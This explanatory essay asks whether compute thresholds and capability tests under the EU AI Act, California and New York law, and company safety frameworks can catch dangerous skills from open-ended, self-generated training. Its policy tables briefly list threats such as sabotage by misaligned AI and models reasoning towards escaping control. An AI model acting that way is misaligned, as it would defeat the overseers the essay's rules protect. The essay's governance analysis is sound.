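# Whether compute thresholds and capability tests can govern open-ended AI training runs

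## Open-ended training and the two kinds of trigger

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Governments and the companies that build these models have adopted rules to catch dangerous ones before they help someone do things like attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Each rule needs a trigger, a measured condition that starts a duty to test the model, report it to an authority, add safeguards, or pause. Most rules use one of two triggers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which duties begin. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a named area, such as cyberattack, at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers run tests to find out whether a model has reached it.

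Both triggers are easiest to apply when developers decide in advance what a model will practise. In an open-ended training run, the system keeps generating its own practice tasks, so it may gain skills that its compute does not predict and no existing test covers. It is unclear whether either trigger would detect these skills in time.

### Fixed tasks and self-generated tasks

A training run changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For a language model, it usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model tries tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards behaviour that scores a higher reward. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI. They describe an RL task as having an environment (such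 as a copy of a spreadsheet program), a prompt that sets an objective, and a grader that scores the attempt. People still write most of these tasks, either in the laboratories' own teams or at specialist firms, which typically charge 200 to 2,000 dollars per task.

A rough parallel is a cook who works through a book of two hundred recipes. Anyone who has read the book knows more or less what the cook will be able to make at the end, so an inspector can use it to list the hazards. A second cook starts from the same book but invents a slightly harder dish after each success. After a year, this cook may be bottling vegetables in oil, which can breed botulism. An inspector who checks only the knives and the refrigerator will miss that hazard, and so will one who tracks only the hours spent in the kitchen.

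Training on a fixed set of tasks also has a natural end. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that a model stops learning anything new once such training converges. This is partly because common RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and favour the better ones, so a task that the model always solves, or never solves, teaches it nothing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Somebody then has to supply harder tasks.

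A self-generated task is a training problem or environment that the system proposes, rather than one its developers wrote. If the system can keep proposing tasks at the edge of its own ability, training need not stall when the original set runs out. The method in *Frontier Learning* (2026) falls between developer-written and self-generated tasks. A procedural generator (a program that produces problems at many levels of difficulty) supplies the tasks, and the training algorithm keeps choosing the levels from which the model currently learns most. The generator keeps producing new problems, but its design limits what kinds they can be.

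### A definition of open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended, for a given observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An endless supply of tasks is therefore not enough. A program that sets additions with ever more digits never runs out of tasks, but nobody learns much from watching it. Artifacts can be aircraft designs, computer programs or successive versions of a model in training. Model versions matter most for oversight, since a regulator wants to predict what the next one will be able to do.

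Suppose that the observer watches the artifacts up to time $t$ and builds a predictive model from them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ stand for the error of that model, frozen at time $t$, when it predicts the artifact of a later time $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over any randomness in what the system produces. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

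In words: whichever later artifact the frozen observer considers, another one that is harder to predict is still to come. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the observer may update. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any future artifact better than one who has seen less.

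Novelty and learnability each rule out systems that the other would allow. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn the statistics of the noise, but after that it no longer surprises them, so the novelty condition fails. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could not learn from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject might not find them new.

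Real systems also run out of novelty. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. They call it finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about a month, because its novelty begins to level off after that much training. A horizon of that length still matters for governance, because a month of unforeseen skills could include a harmful one. The formula for novelty requires prediction errors to keep rising but sets no minimum for the rise, so a system could satisfy it with surprises that grow by ever smaller amounts. Calling a run open-ended describes how predictable its results are to a particular observer, not whether they are harmful, and most of the surprises may well be harmless.

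By this standard, a language model trained only on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for an observer who can model that collection. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents. They place current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, with agents that keep a memory or modify themselves in between. They describe fully open-ended systems as "not yet widely deployed".

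By early October 2026, no frontier laboratory had publicly reported running a fully open-ended system, though several companies were moving in that direction. The Japanese company Sakana AI states that it is building "open-ended, adaptive architectures" that improve themselves, and has set up a laboratory to do so. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development. "Leads" here means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Such automated research differs from a training run that sets its own tasks, although it could well produce one. Published results are more modest. *Could AI ever build itself?*, in Live Science, describes an experiment in which an AI system tried training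 techniques on a model with 30 billion parameters and slightly raised its benchmark scores over four rounds. The same article quotes Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, who calls the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself "nonsense".

The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence. Barber and Denain found that the market for RL tasks operates largely in secret, and that even firms that sell environments often do not know how their customers use them.

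### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the usual approximation for models of the standard "transformer" design:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

$P$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. Running a token through the model (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each weight should change (the backward pass) takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

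*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of its two models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. This is about 3% below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages, which would need to add only about 3% to push the total over the threshold. The choice of parameter count matters far more, because using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 33.

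The formula suits pretraining, where the data already exist. A run that makes its own tasks also has to write them, attempt them and often grade the attempts. Much of this work uses inference compute, which is computation spent running a model rather than changing its weights. Whether the run reaches a threshold can depend on how the rule counts inference compute that feeds back into training.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain why regulators use training compute as a measure. More compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a threshold puts the burden on developers with large budgets. But Erben and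 colleagues warn that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They attribute this to models that use more computation for reasoning after training, to training data generated by other models, and to "self-play", in which a system improves by playing against itself. Self-play and generated data closely resemble self-generated tasks, so compute is becoming a less accurate proxy for capability in the area where governing open-ended training would depend on it.

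For reasons like these, few specialists want compute to determine what a developer may do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend it as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They would base larger decisions, including whether to pause, mainly on capability thresholds.

### From a threat model to a safeguard

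A developer derives a capability threshold from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from a water company. It has to find a weakness in the company's network, break in, move to the machines that control the pumps, and make its demand. The gang can do everything except find and exploit the weakness, which takes rare expertise. A model that supplied this expertise would remove the obstacle, so the developer sets a capability threshold at roughly that level of skill.

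A dangerous-capability test uses proxy tasks to measure whether a model could cause a specific kind of severe harm. For example, testers can't responsibly let a model attack a real water company, so they build practice networks with planted flaws and count how many it breaks into. The developer also needs to schedule the tests, such as before each release or at intervals during training, and decide beforehand which safeguards a high score will trigger. These could include restricting access to the model or tightening security around its weights.

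The chain can break at several points, and the first, threat modeling, is probably the most serious for open-ended training. Koessler and colleagues write that a threat model should ideally contain every pathway to harm, but that this is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so developers may have to begin with a few key scenarios. The three frontier company policies they surveyed in 2024 concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy, with a few other areas. If nobody has connected a skill with a scenario, that skill has no threshold, and therefore no test or safeguard.

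Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark-style tests can both overstate and understate what a model can do in deployment, because they favour tasks that testers can specify exactly, grade automatically and run quickly and cheaply. Training on self-generated tasks could cause either error. A system that invents tasks much like the test would score well without being equally good at the real activity it stands for, while one that practised long, untidy projects might be far more capable than a short test would show.

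### Four questions for each case

Whether a trigger would work on a particular run depends on four questions, and a trigger that does well on one can fail on another.

1. Is the run counted? A run can stay below a compute threshold, or use computation that the rule leaves out. A company's testing policy can likewise pass over a model that the company regards as a minor update or never intends to release.

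2. Does the measured quantity predict the skills gained? Two runs with the same total of FLOP can practise entirely different things. A test score is a better guide to skills that resemble the test, and a poorer one the further the run has moved away from them.

3. Does any test target those skills? This depends on whether somebody imagined the skill and wrote a threat model for it beforehand. An open-ended run makes that harder by definition, since it keeps producing results that an observer with a fixed model of it finds more difficult to predict.

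4. Does the result arrive before harm is possible? Compute has the advantage here, because a developer can estimate it before the run begins. A test needs a model to examine, and the model may already be able to act. Hughes and colleagues note that the danger grows when an open-ended system takes immediate action in an environment. If a system in training can reach real computers, a test that the developer schedules for the week before public release could come months too late.

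## The legal compute thresholds, applied to a run that makes its own data

A system that writes its own problems may spend more compute generating text than learning from it. Two laws with the same threshold could therefore treat the same run differently if they require developers to count different computations.

### What the European Union counts

The AI Act gives extra duties to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute is only evidence of these capabilities, which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A provider whose model crosses that threshold must notify the European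 Commission within two weeks. The provider can contest the presumption, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to add up the total compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The annex's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. The annex does not mention reinforcement learning (RL), but the rule covers it because RL changes the model's weights.

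The Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data that a model has generated), as long as the public cannot access the data. This includes the compute for discarded samples. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider had to generate them all to select the best.

Applied to a run that sets its own tasks, the annex gives roughly these results:

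| Part of the run | Does it count towards $10^{25}$ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Changing the weights, in pretraining or RL | Yes |
| Writing problems and attempts for the model to learn from | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Generating attempts that the system then discards | Yes, if they belong to the same non-public data |
| Training a separate model to grade the attempts | No |
| Running that grader | The annex does not list it, but the general rule suggests yes |
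| Tests that serve only to measure the model | No |
| Failed experiments from which only people learn | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose skills the developer then transfers to a smaller one | No |

Some of these distinctions are harder to draw when the system directs its own training. Suppose it spends a week inventing logic puzzles, gains nothing from them and turns to programming. If engineers noticed the failure and redesigned the generator, the week looks like an exempt experiment. But if the system recorded the failure itself and used the record to choose its next tasks, the puzzles did contribute to its later abilities, and the general rule seems to include them. Similarly, the exemption covers purely diagnostic tests, but a system that tests itself to find problems at the edge of its ability uses the scores to steer its training.

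The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Oddly, a literal reading of this exemption would let a developer lower its compute total by publishing the problems and attempts that its own system had produced.

Some in industry wanted a narrower count. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for removing the requirement to track compute used for synthetic data, on the grounds that this compute has no direct connection with the data in the final mixture for a large pretraining run. This objection is fair for a laboratory where many teams generate data and only a few files are used, but much weaker for a run in which one system generates the data and immediately learns from them, since the developer can log both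 steps.

### When the count starts and stops

Providers should estimate the total compute before they begin the large pretraining run. The Act's reasoning is that developers know roughly how much compute such a run will use, because they have to plan it and allocate hardware in advance. This is less true of open-ended training, which a developer may continue for as long as it produces something useful. The European Commission partly covers this case by telling providers whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's life.

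The Commission also treats everything the same provider does to a model after pretraining begins as part of one life cycle, so a company cannot reset the compute count by calling each month's weights a new model. This may be the European rule's most useful feature for open-ended training, because the total keeps growing for as long as the run continues.

However, the estimated count only has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider could report $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith when the true total was almost $1.3 \times 10^{25}$.

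A more serious gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that intends to sell a model may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, such as a process that is essential to a service for customers. But the threshold might never apply to a laboratory that runs an open-ended system purely as an experiment, with no plan to release it. If the danger lies in what the system can do while it trains, the duty would then start too late or not at all.

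### When somebody else continues the training

Many developers publish their models' weights, so another company can download a model and train it further. The European Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

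If the original model already carried systemic risk, a company that passes this mark takes on the full set of duties and must notify the Commission. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other models it is about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, because the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model is $10^{23}$.

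The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present. However, the fraction measures how much compute the second company uses, and a small amount of well-chosen training can have a large effect. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers on the blog Technology's Legal Edge report seeing fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) quickly make a material difference to a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. They do not name the models or give measurements, so this observation from practice does not test the rule.

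The fraction also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and publishes it. A second company then spends $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP training it further on self-generated tasks. The resulting model has taken $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train in total, which is over the threshold. But the first company stopped below the threshold, and the second used only 22% as much compute as the first, so the second company is not a provider under the indicative test. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, but it would first have to find out about the change.

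### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training used less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from an advisory scientific panel. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, lists some of the criteria: the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the model's kinds of input and output. None of these sets a minimum, so the Commission could in principle designate a small model that had taught itself something dangerous.

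The European Commission may not get the information it needs in time. A provider's duties begin when its model crosses the compute threshold, but if the Commission designates the model instead, they begin only when the provider is told of the decision. According to the Commission, providers currently have to notify it only on the basis of compute, used either for the original training or for a modification. A developer that discovers a surprising skill in a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP therefore does not have to notify anyone under this procedure, although the model may legally belong to the higher class if its capabilities match those of the leading models. It is also unclear how the law would treat a model that matched the leading models in one dangerous skill but trailed them in everything else.

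The pressure is mostly to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass $10^{25}$ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. LexisNexis, in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. That order makes sense if the main problem is too many ordinary models above the threshold, but it does little for unusual models below it, whose regulation depends on the criteria. The EU's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus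 On AI Enters Into Force*, kept the original timetable for general-purpose models.

### California and New York

The two American state laws set their thresholds at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, adds together the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification by the developer. The European annex does not name RL, so readers have to infer that it counts. California's definition does not mention synthetic data or discarded attempts. A developer could argue that generating practice problems is not training, and a regulator could answer that the RL run could not happen without them.

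New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, $10^{26}$. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models that a developer trains to reproduce a frontier model's outputs (distillation), if the distillation costs more than 5 million dollars. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, at a cost of more than 10 million dollars (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). A fixed amount is easier to apply than a fraction of the original training compute, because the company modifying the model does not need to know how much compute the original developer used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost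 and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

### How much self-training fits below the threshold

Take a model with 30 billion active parameters (the ones it uses on each token) that learns from 20 trillion tokens of text. Its pretraining compute is

$$6 \times (30 \times 10^{9}) \times (20 \times 10^{12}) = 3.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The model then starts to generate its own problems and attempts, and trains on 10% of the tokens that it produces. With $N$ active parameters, generating a token costs about $2N$ FLOP and learning from one about $6N$. If the system generates $G$ tokens and learns from a share $f$ of them, the total is

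$$C = 3.6 \times 10^{24} + 2NG + 6NfG.$$

The model has $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP left before it reaches the European threshold. If both costs count, each generated token uses $2N + 0.6N = 2.6N$, or $7.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, and the run reaches the threshold after about 82 trillion generated tokens. If only learning counts, each generated token adds $0.6N$, or $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, and the run can produce about 356 trillion. The higher American figure widens the range further:

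| Threshold | Generation and learning count | Only learning counts |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 82 trillion tokens | 356 trillion tokens |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 1,236 trillion tokens | 5,356 trillion tokens |

The first column applies to the European rule as long as the data stay private. Even under that column, the run could make many attempts before reaching the threshold. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 82 trillion tokens is enough for 8.2 billion attempts, and the system would learn from 820 million of them.

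The choice of rule matters more when the system is selective. If it keeps only 1% of what it writes, the broad count still reaches $10^{25}$ after about 104 trillion tokens, but the narrow count reaches it only after about 3,556 trillion. A rule that ignored generation would thus be most lenient towards systems that search hardest for useful practice. If the same model also read every token once to grade it, and the rule counted this at another $2N$ per token, the run would reach the threshold sooner, after about 46 trillion tokens.

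A second company that took over the finished model would have its own limit of a third of the original compute, or $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Under that definition, the company could probably generate about 67 trillion tokens before it became a provider under the indicative test.

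This arithmetic doesn't show how much the model would learn, but some older estimates suggest it could be a lot. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite research in which improvements after pretraining raised capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. They also report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pretraining compute. The highest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

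For the model in the example, a fivefold gain would match the performance of a model trained with $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, well above the European threshold. If the extra training took 1% of the original compute, the official total would be only about $3.64 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. These multipliers are upper estimates for a mixture of techniques, and none come from systems that set their own tasks, so they do not predict what such a run would achieve, but they make it plausible that a large gain in skill could come long before the count reaches $10^{25}$. Changes to the code and tools around a model can also improve its performance without adding training compute.

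### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote one of the fullest defences of compute thresholds. They treat compute as an initial filter, as Koessler and colleagues do in their work on risk thresholds, and leave the choice of safeguards to closer study. The filter is meant to let regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding those models. A regulator may require precautions based on compute alone, but should be able to lift them if they prove unnecessary.

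Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade because, for a given architecture and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and therefore less risky model. But a system that generates better practice for itself is changing the training method, so two runs with the same compute may no longer be comparable. They accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, though they think the shift might be gradual. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but it is less reassuring about a single run that finds an unusually productive way to practice.

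They recommend counting only pretraining compute, a narrower measure than EU law uses, for three reasons. The scaling laws that link compute to performance describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and developers fine-tune the same model too often for regulators to keep remeasuring it. The second reason fails for the run in the example, because its self-training would have used 1.8 times as much compute as its pretraining by the time the total reached $10^{25}$ FLOP. A pretraining-only count would stay at $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP however long the run continued. The first reason still has some force, because no established law would let a regulator predict the capability of a model that had spent most of its compute on self-generated tasks. But that is a reason to distrust any threshold for such a run, and leaving self-training out of the total does not solve the problem.

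Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known criticism, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in 2024. She questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her observation that many techniques greatly improve performance without adding to training FLOP, so thresholds do not capture them at all. Heim and Koessler reply that she identifies relevant challenges but pays too little attention to thresholds' role as a first filter.

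This reply works well when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because its developer pays for an unnecessary evaluation and the regulator moves on. But open-ended training makes it more likely that a model with a dangerous skill will stay below the threshold. A two-stage system would not test that model, because crossing the compute threshold is what triggers the tests. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and they expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. They also say that regulators will need to add other measures to the extent that scaling laws stop holding. However, a first filter has to be cheap and available early, which rules out capability tests, at least for now. Their argument therefore supports keeping the compute threshold, but it gives no reason to treat a model below it as safe.

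### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos accept compute thresholds and try to fix their weaknesses. They examine four techniques that let a developer use less training compute while keeping or improving a model's capabilities, and propose a correction for each.

The first is fine-tuning. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, set an American reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 but didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommend counting it when it exceeds 15%. In the example, this would exclude roughly the first 6.9 trillion generated tokens, even if generation counted. The European rule is stricter because it counts the provider's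 own fine-tuning from the start.

The second is model reuse, which includes distillation. If a smaller model can learn from a larger one with about a tenth of the usual compute, its compute total understates its ability, so they suggest that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute. In open-ended training, a company could let one model discover skills over a long run and then distil them into another. Under the European Commission's approach, the second model's total would include the compute used to generate any private data for the transfer, but not the compute used to train the first model.

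Their third technique is model expansion, which means enlarging an existing model instead of training a large one from scratch. They put the saving at 20% to 76% and would adjust the total to account for it.

The last loophole is to train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually reduces training compute by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They ask regulators to take this into account. European law already counts inference that produces private training data, but not the inference a finished model uses to answer questions.

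Each repair converts a known technique into an equivalent amount of ordinary training, which is reasonable when somebody has measured the technique. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their conversion rates come from experiments not designed for the purpose. Their evidence on fine-tuning, for example, includes three families of models that developers had fine-tuned on prepared data, with less than 10% of the original compute in every case. An open-ended system may change what it practises from one week to the next, so a regulator could not know beforehand which rate to apply, and a rate from last month's tasks might be wrong for this month's. The repairs would still give a regulator a better chance of adding up the compute when a company deliberately splits a run into stages or moves work from one model to another to stay under the threshold.

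### The argument from unknown dangers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption, behind the case against compute so far, that a capability test would do better if someone ran it. The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop training runs above an agreed amount of compute. The group behind it, which includes a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI, rejected dangerous-capability tests as the trigger because they do not address unknown ways for a system to fail.

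Aviation regulators can estimate risks from long records of accidents. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and some of its failures may be impossible to predict. A compute threshold applies to every large run whatever the model learns, so regulators can use it without predicting those failures. On this view, the unpredictability of open-ended training is a reason to prefer compute thresholds to capability tests.

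The argument is sound for tests, but it supports a compute threshold only if dangerous surprises need a lot of compute. The example shows why this is uncertain. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{25}$ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals use for an initial ceiling, and a system could make billions of attempts at its own problems without reaching it. A threshold low enough to stop such a run early would also stop a large amount of ordinary training. Because the proposal uses compute to decide what a developer may do at all, missing a dangerous run or stopping an ordinary one would be a far more serious mistake than requiring an unnecessary evaluation under Heim and Koessler's scheme.

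The proposal does have one practical advantage for runs that generate their own data, because it would enforce the limit partly through tamper-proof hardware caps on the number of operations chips can perform. A chip does the same arithmetic whether a model is writing a problem, attempting it or learning from it, so a cap could cover all three without the European annex's distinctions. But it would also need some way to separate training from serving customers, or a popular model could use up its allowance by answering questions.

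Because a fixed threshold would become outdated as training methods improved, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it using broad capability tests. The panel would lower the threshold for everyone when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, but would keep a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Broad tests suit this task better than a test for, say, weapons knowledge, because nobody has to name a specific danger in advance. But the panel would still learn only about progress that the tests measure. If a run acquired an unfamiliar skill and scored the same as before on everything else, the threshold would stay where it was.

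## Dangerous-capability tests in company policies and the US executive order

A dangerous-capability test examines the model itself, so it could catch a dangerous model that had stayed below every compute threshold. But frontier companies mostly decide for themselves when to run the tests and which skills to look for, and they publish their rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

Governments are starting to rely on these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, a company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must write a framework that meets the Code's criteria and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European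 Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

### What the policies cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI set out its own approach in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law. Google DeepMind calls the capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "Critical Capability Levels". The EU Code's safety and security chapter sets requirements for all its signatories.

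| Policy | Dangers named | What prompts an assessment | What a positive result requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research and development (R&D) | A report every 3 to 6 months; public release of a "significantly more capable" model; a finding that an internal model poses much greater sabotage or R&D risks | Protections that vary with the danger and a public account of the remaining risk; delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot show that the risk is contained |
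| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Each frontier release, with automated tests for more frequent updates | At "High", safeguards before deployment; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Deployment, and possibly other points in a model's life | No deployment until safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
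| Google DeepMind | Largely the same, with automated AI research and, on an exploratory basis, reasoning that could help a model escape control | Regular testing, without a fixed multiple of compute | Security matched to the level reached; a list of possible deployment safeguards |
| EU Code | The same four as OpenAI's governance framework | Points that the company sets by time, compute or stage of development; a full assessment before the model goes on the market | No release unless the company judges the risks acceptable |

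The same new skill could trigger safeguards at one company but not at another. For example, cyberattack is not one of Anthropic's four thresholds, although Anthropic covers legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents. OpenAI's governance framework applies to the models that the two laws cover, so it depends on their compute thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not, so it is more useful than the governance framework for a small model that has developed a dangerous skill on its own.

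Companies do most of these assessments when they release a model, which is late for an open-ended run. OpenAI's Critical level covers models still in development, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached that level for cyberattacks. But a company can act on a threshold crossed during training only if it tests during training. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this. Its signatories must run lighter tests at suitable points throughout a model's life, but each company chooses the points.

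### Testing at fixed intervals

Earlier policies were more exact about when to test. They used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

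*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains the reasoning behind such intervals. Testers look for precursors, weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If a model lacks them, the developer assumes it is safe to scale the model up by some further amount, and tests again before reaching that limit. The method works only if the gap between the precursors and the dangerous skill is wider than the gap between tests.

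Now suppose that a developer has just tested a model with effective compute $E_0$ and will test again at $4E_0$. It runs an RL phase that costs a fraction $r$ of $E_0$, and each operation in this phase improves the model as much as $m$ operations of the earlier training. The new effective compute is

$$E = E_0(1 + rm).$$

If the phase uses 2% of the earlier compute and is ten times as productive, then $r = 0.02$, $m = 10$ and $E = 1.2E_0$, so no test is due. A single phase of this size would trigger a test only if $m$ reached 150, or 250 under a sixfold rule. If the developer keeps adding phases of this size with $m = 10$, the total reaches $4E_0$ after fifteen phases. At two weeks per phase, that takes 30 weeks, and a skill the model gained in the first phase would go untested for 28 weeks.

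A test every 13 weeks would cut that delay to 11 weeks. Because the calendar interval does not depend on $r$ or $m$, it limits how long a skill can go untested, however little compute the model used to acquire it. But it doesn't limit how much the model learns between tests. A developer that doubled its hardware could fit about twice as many phases into the same interval.

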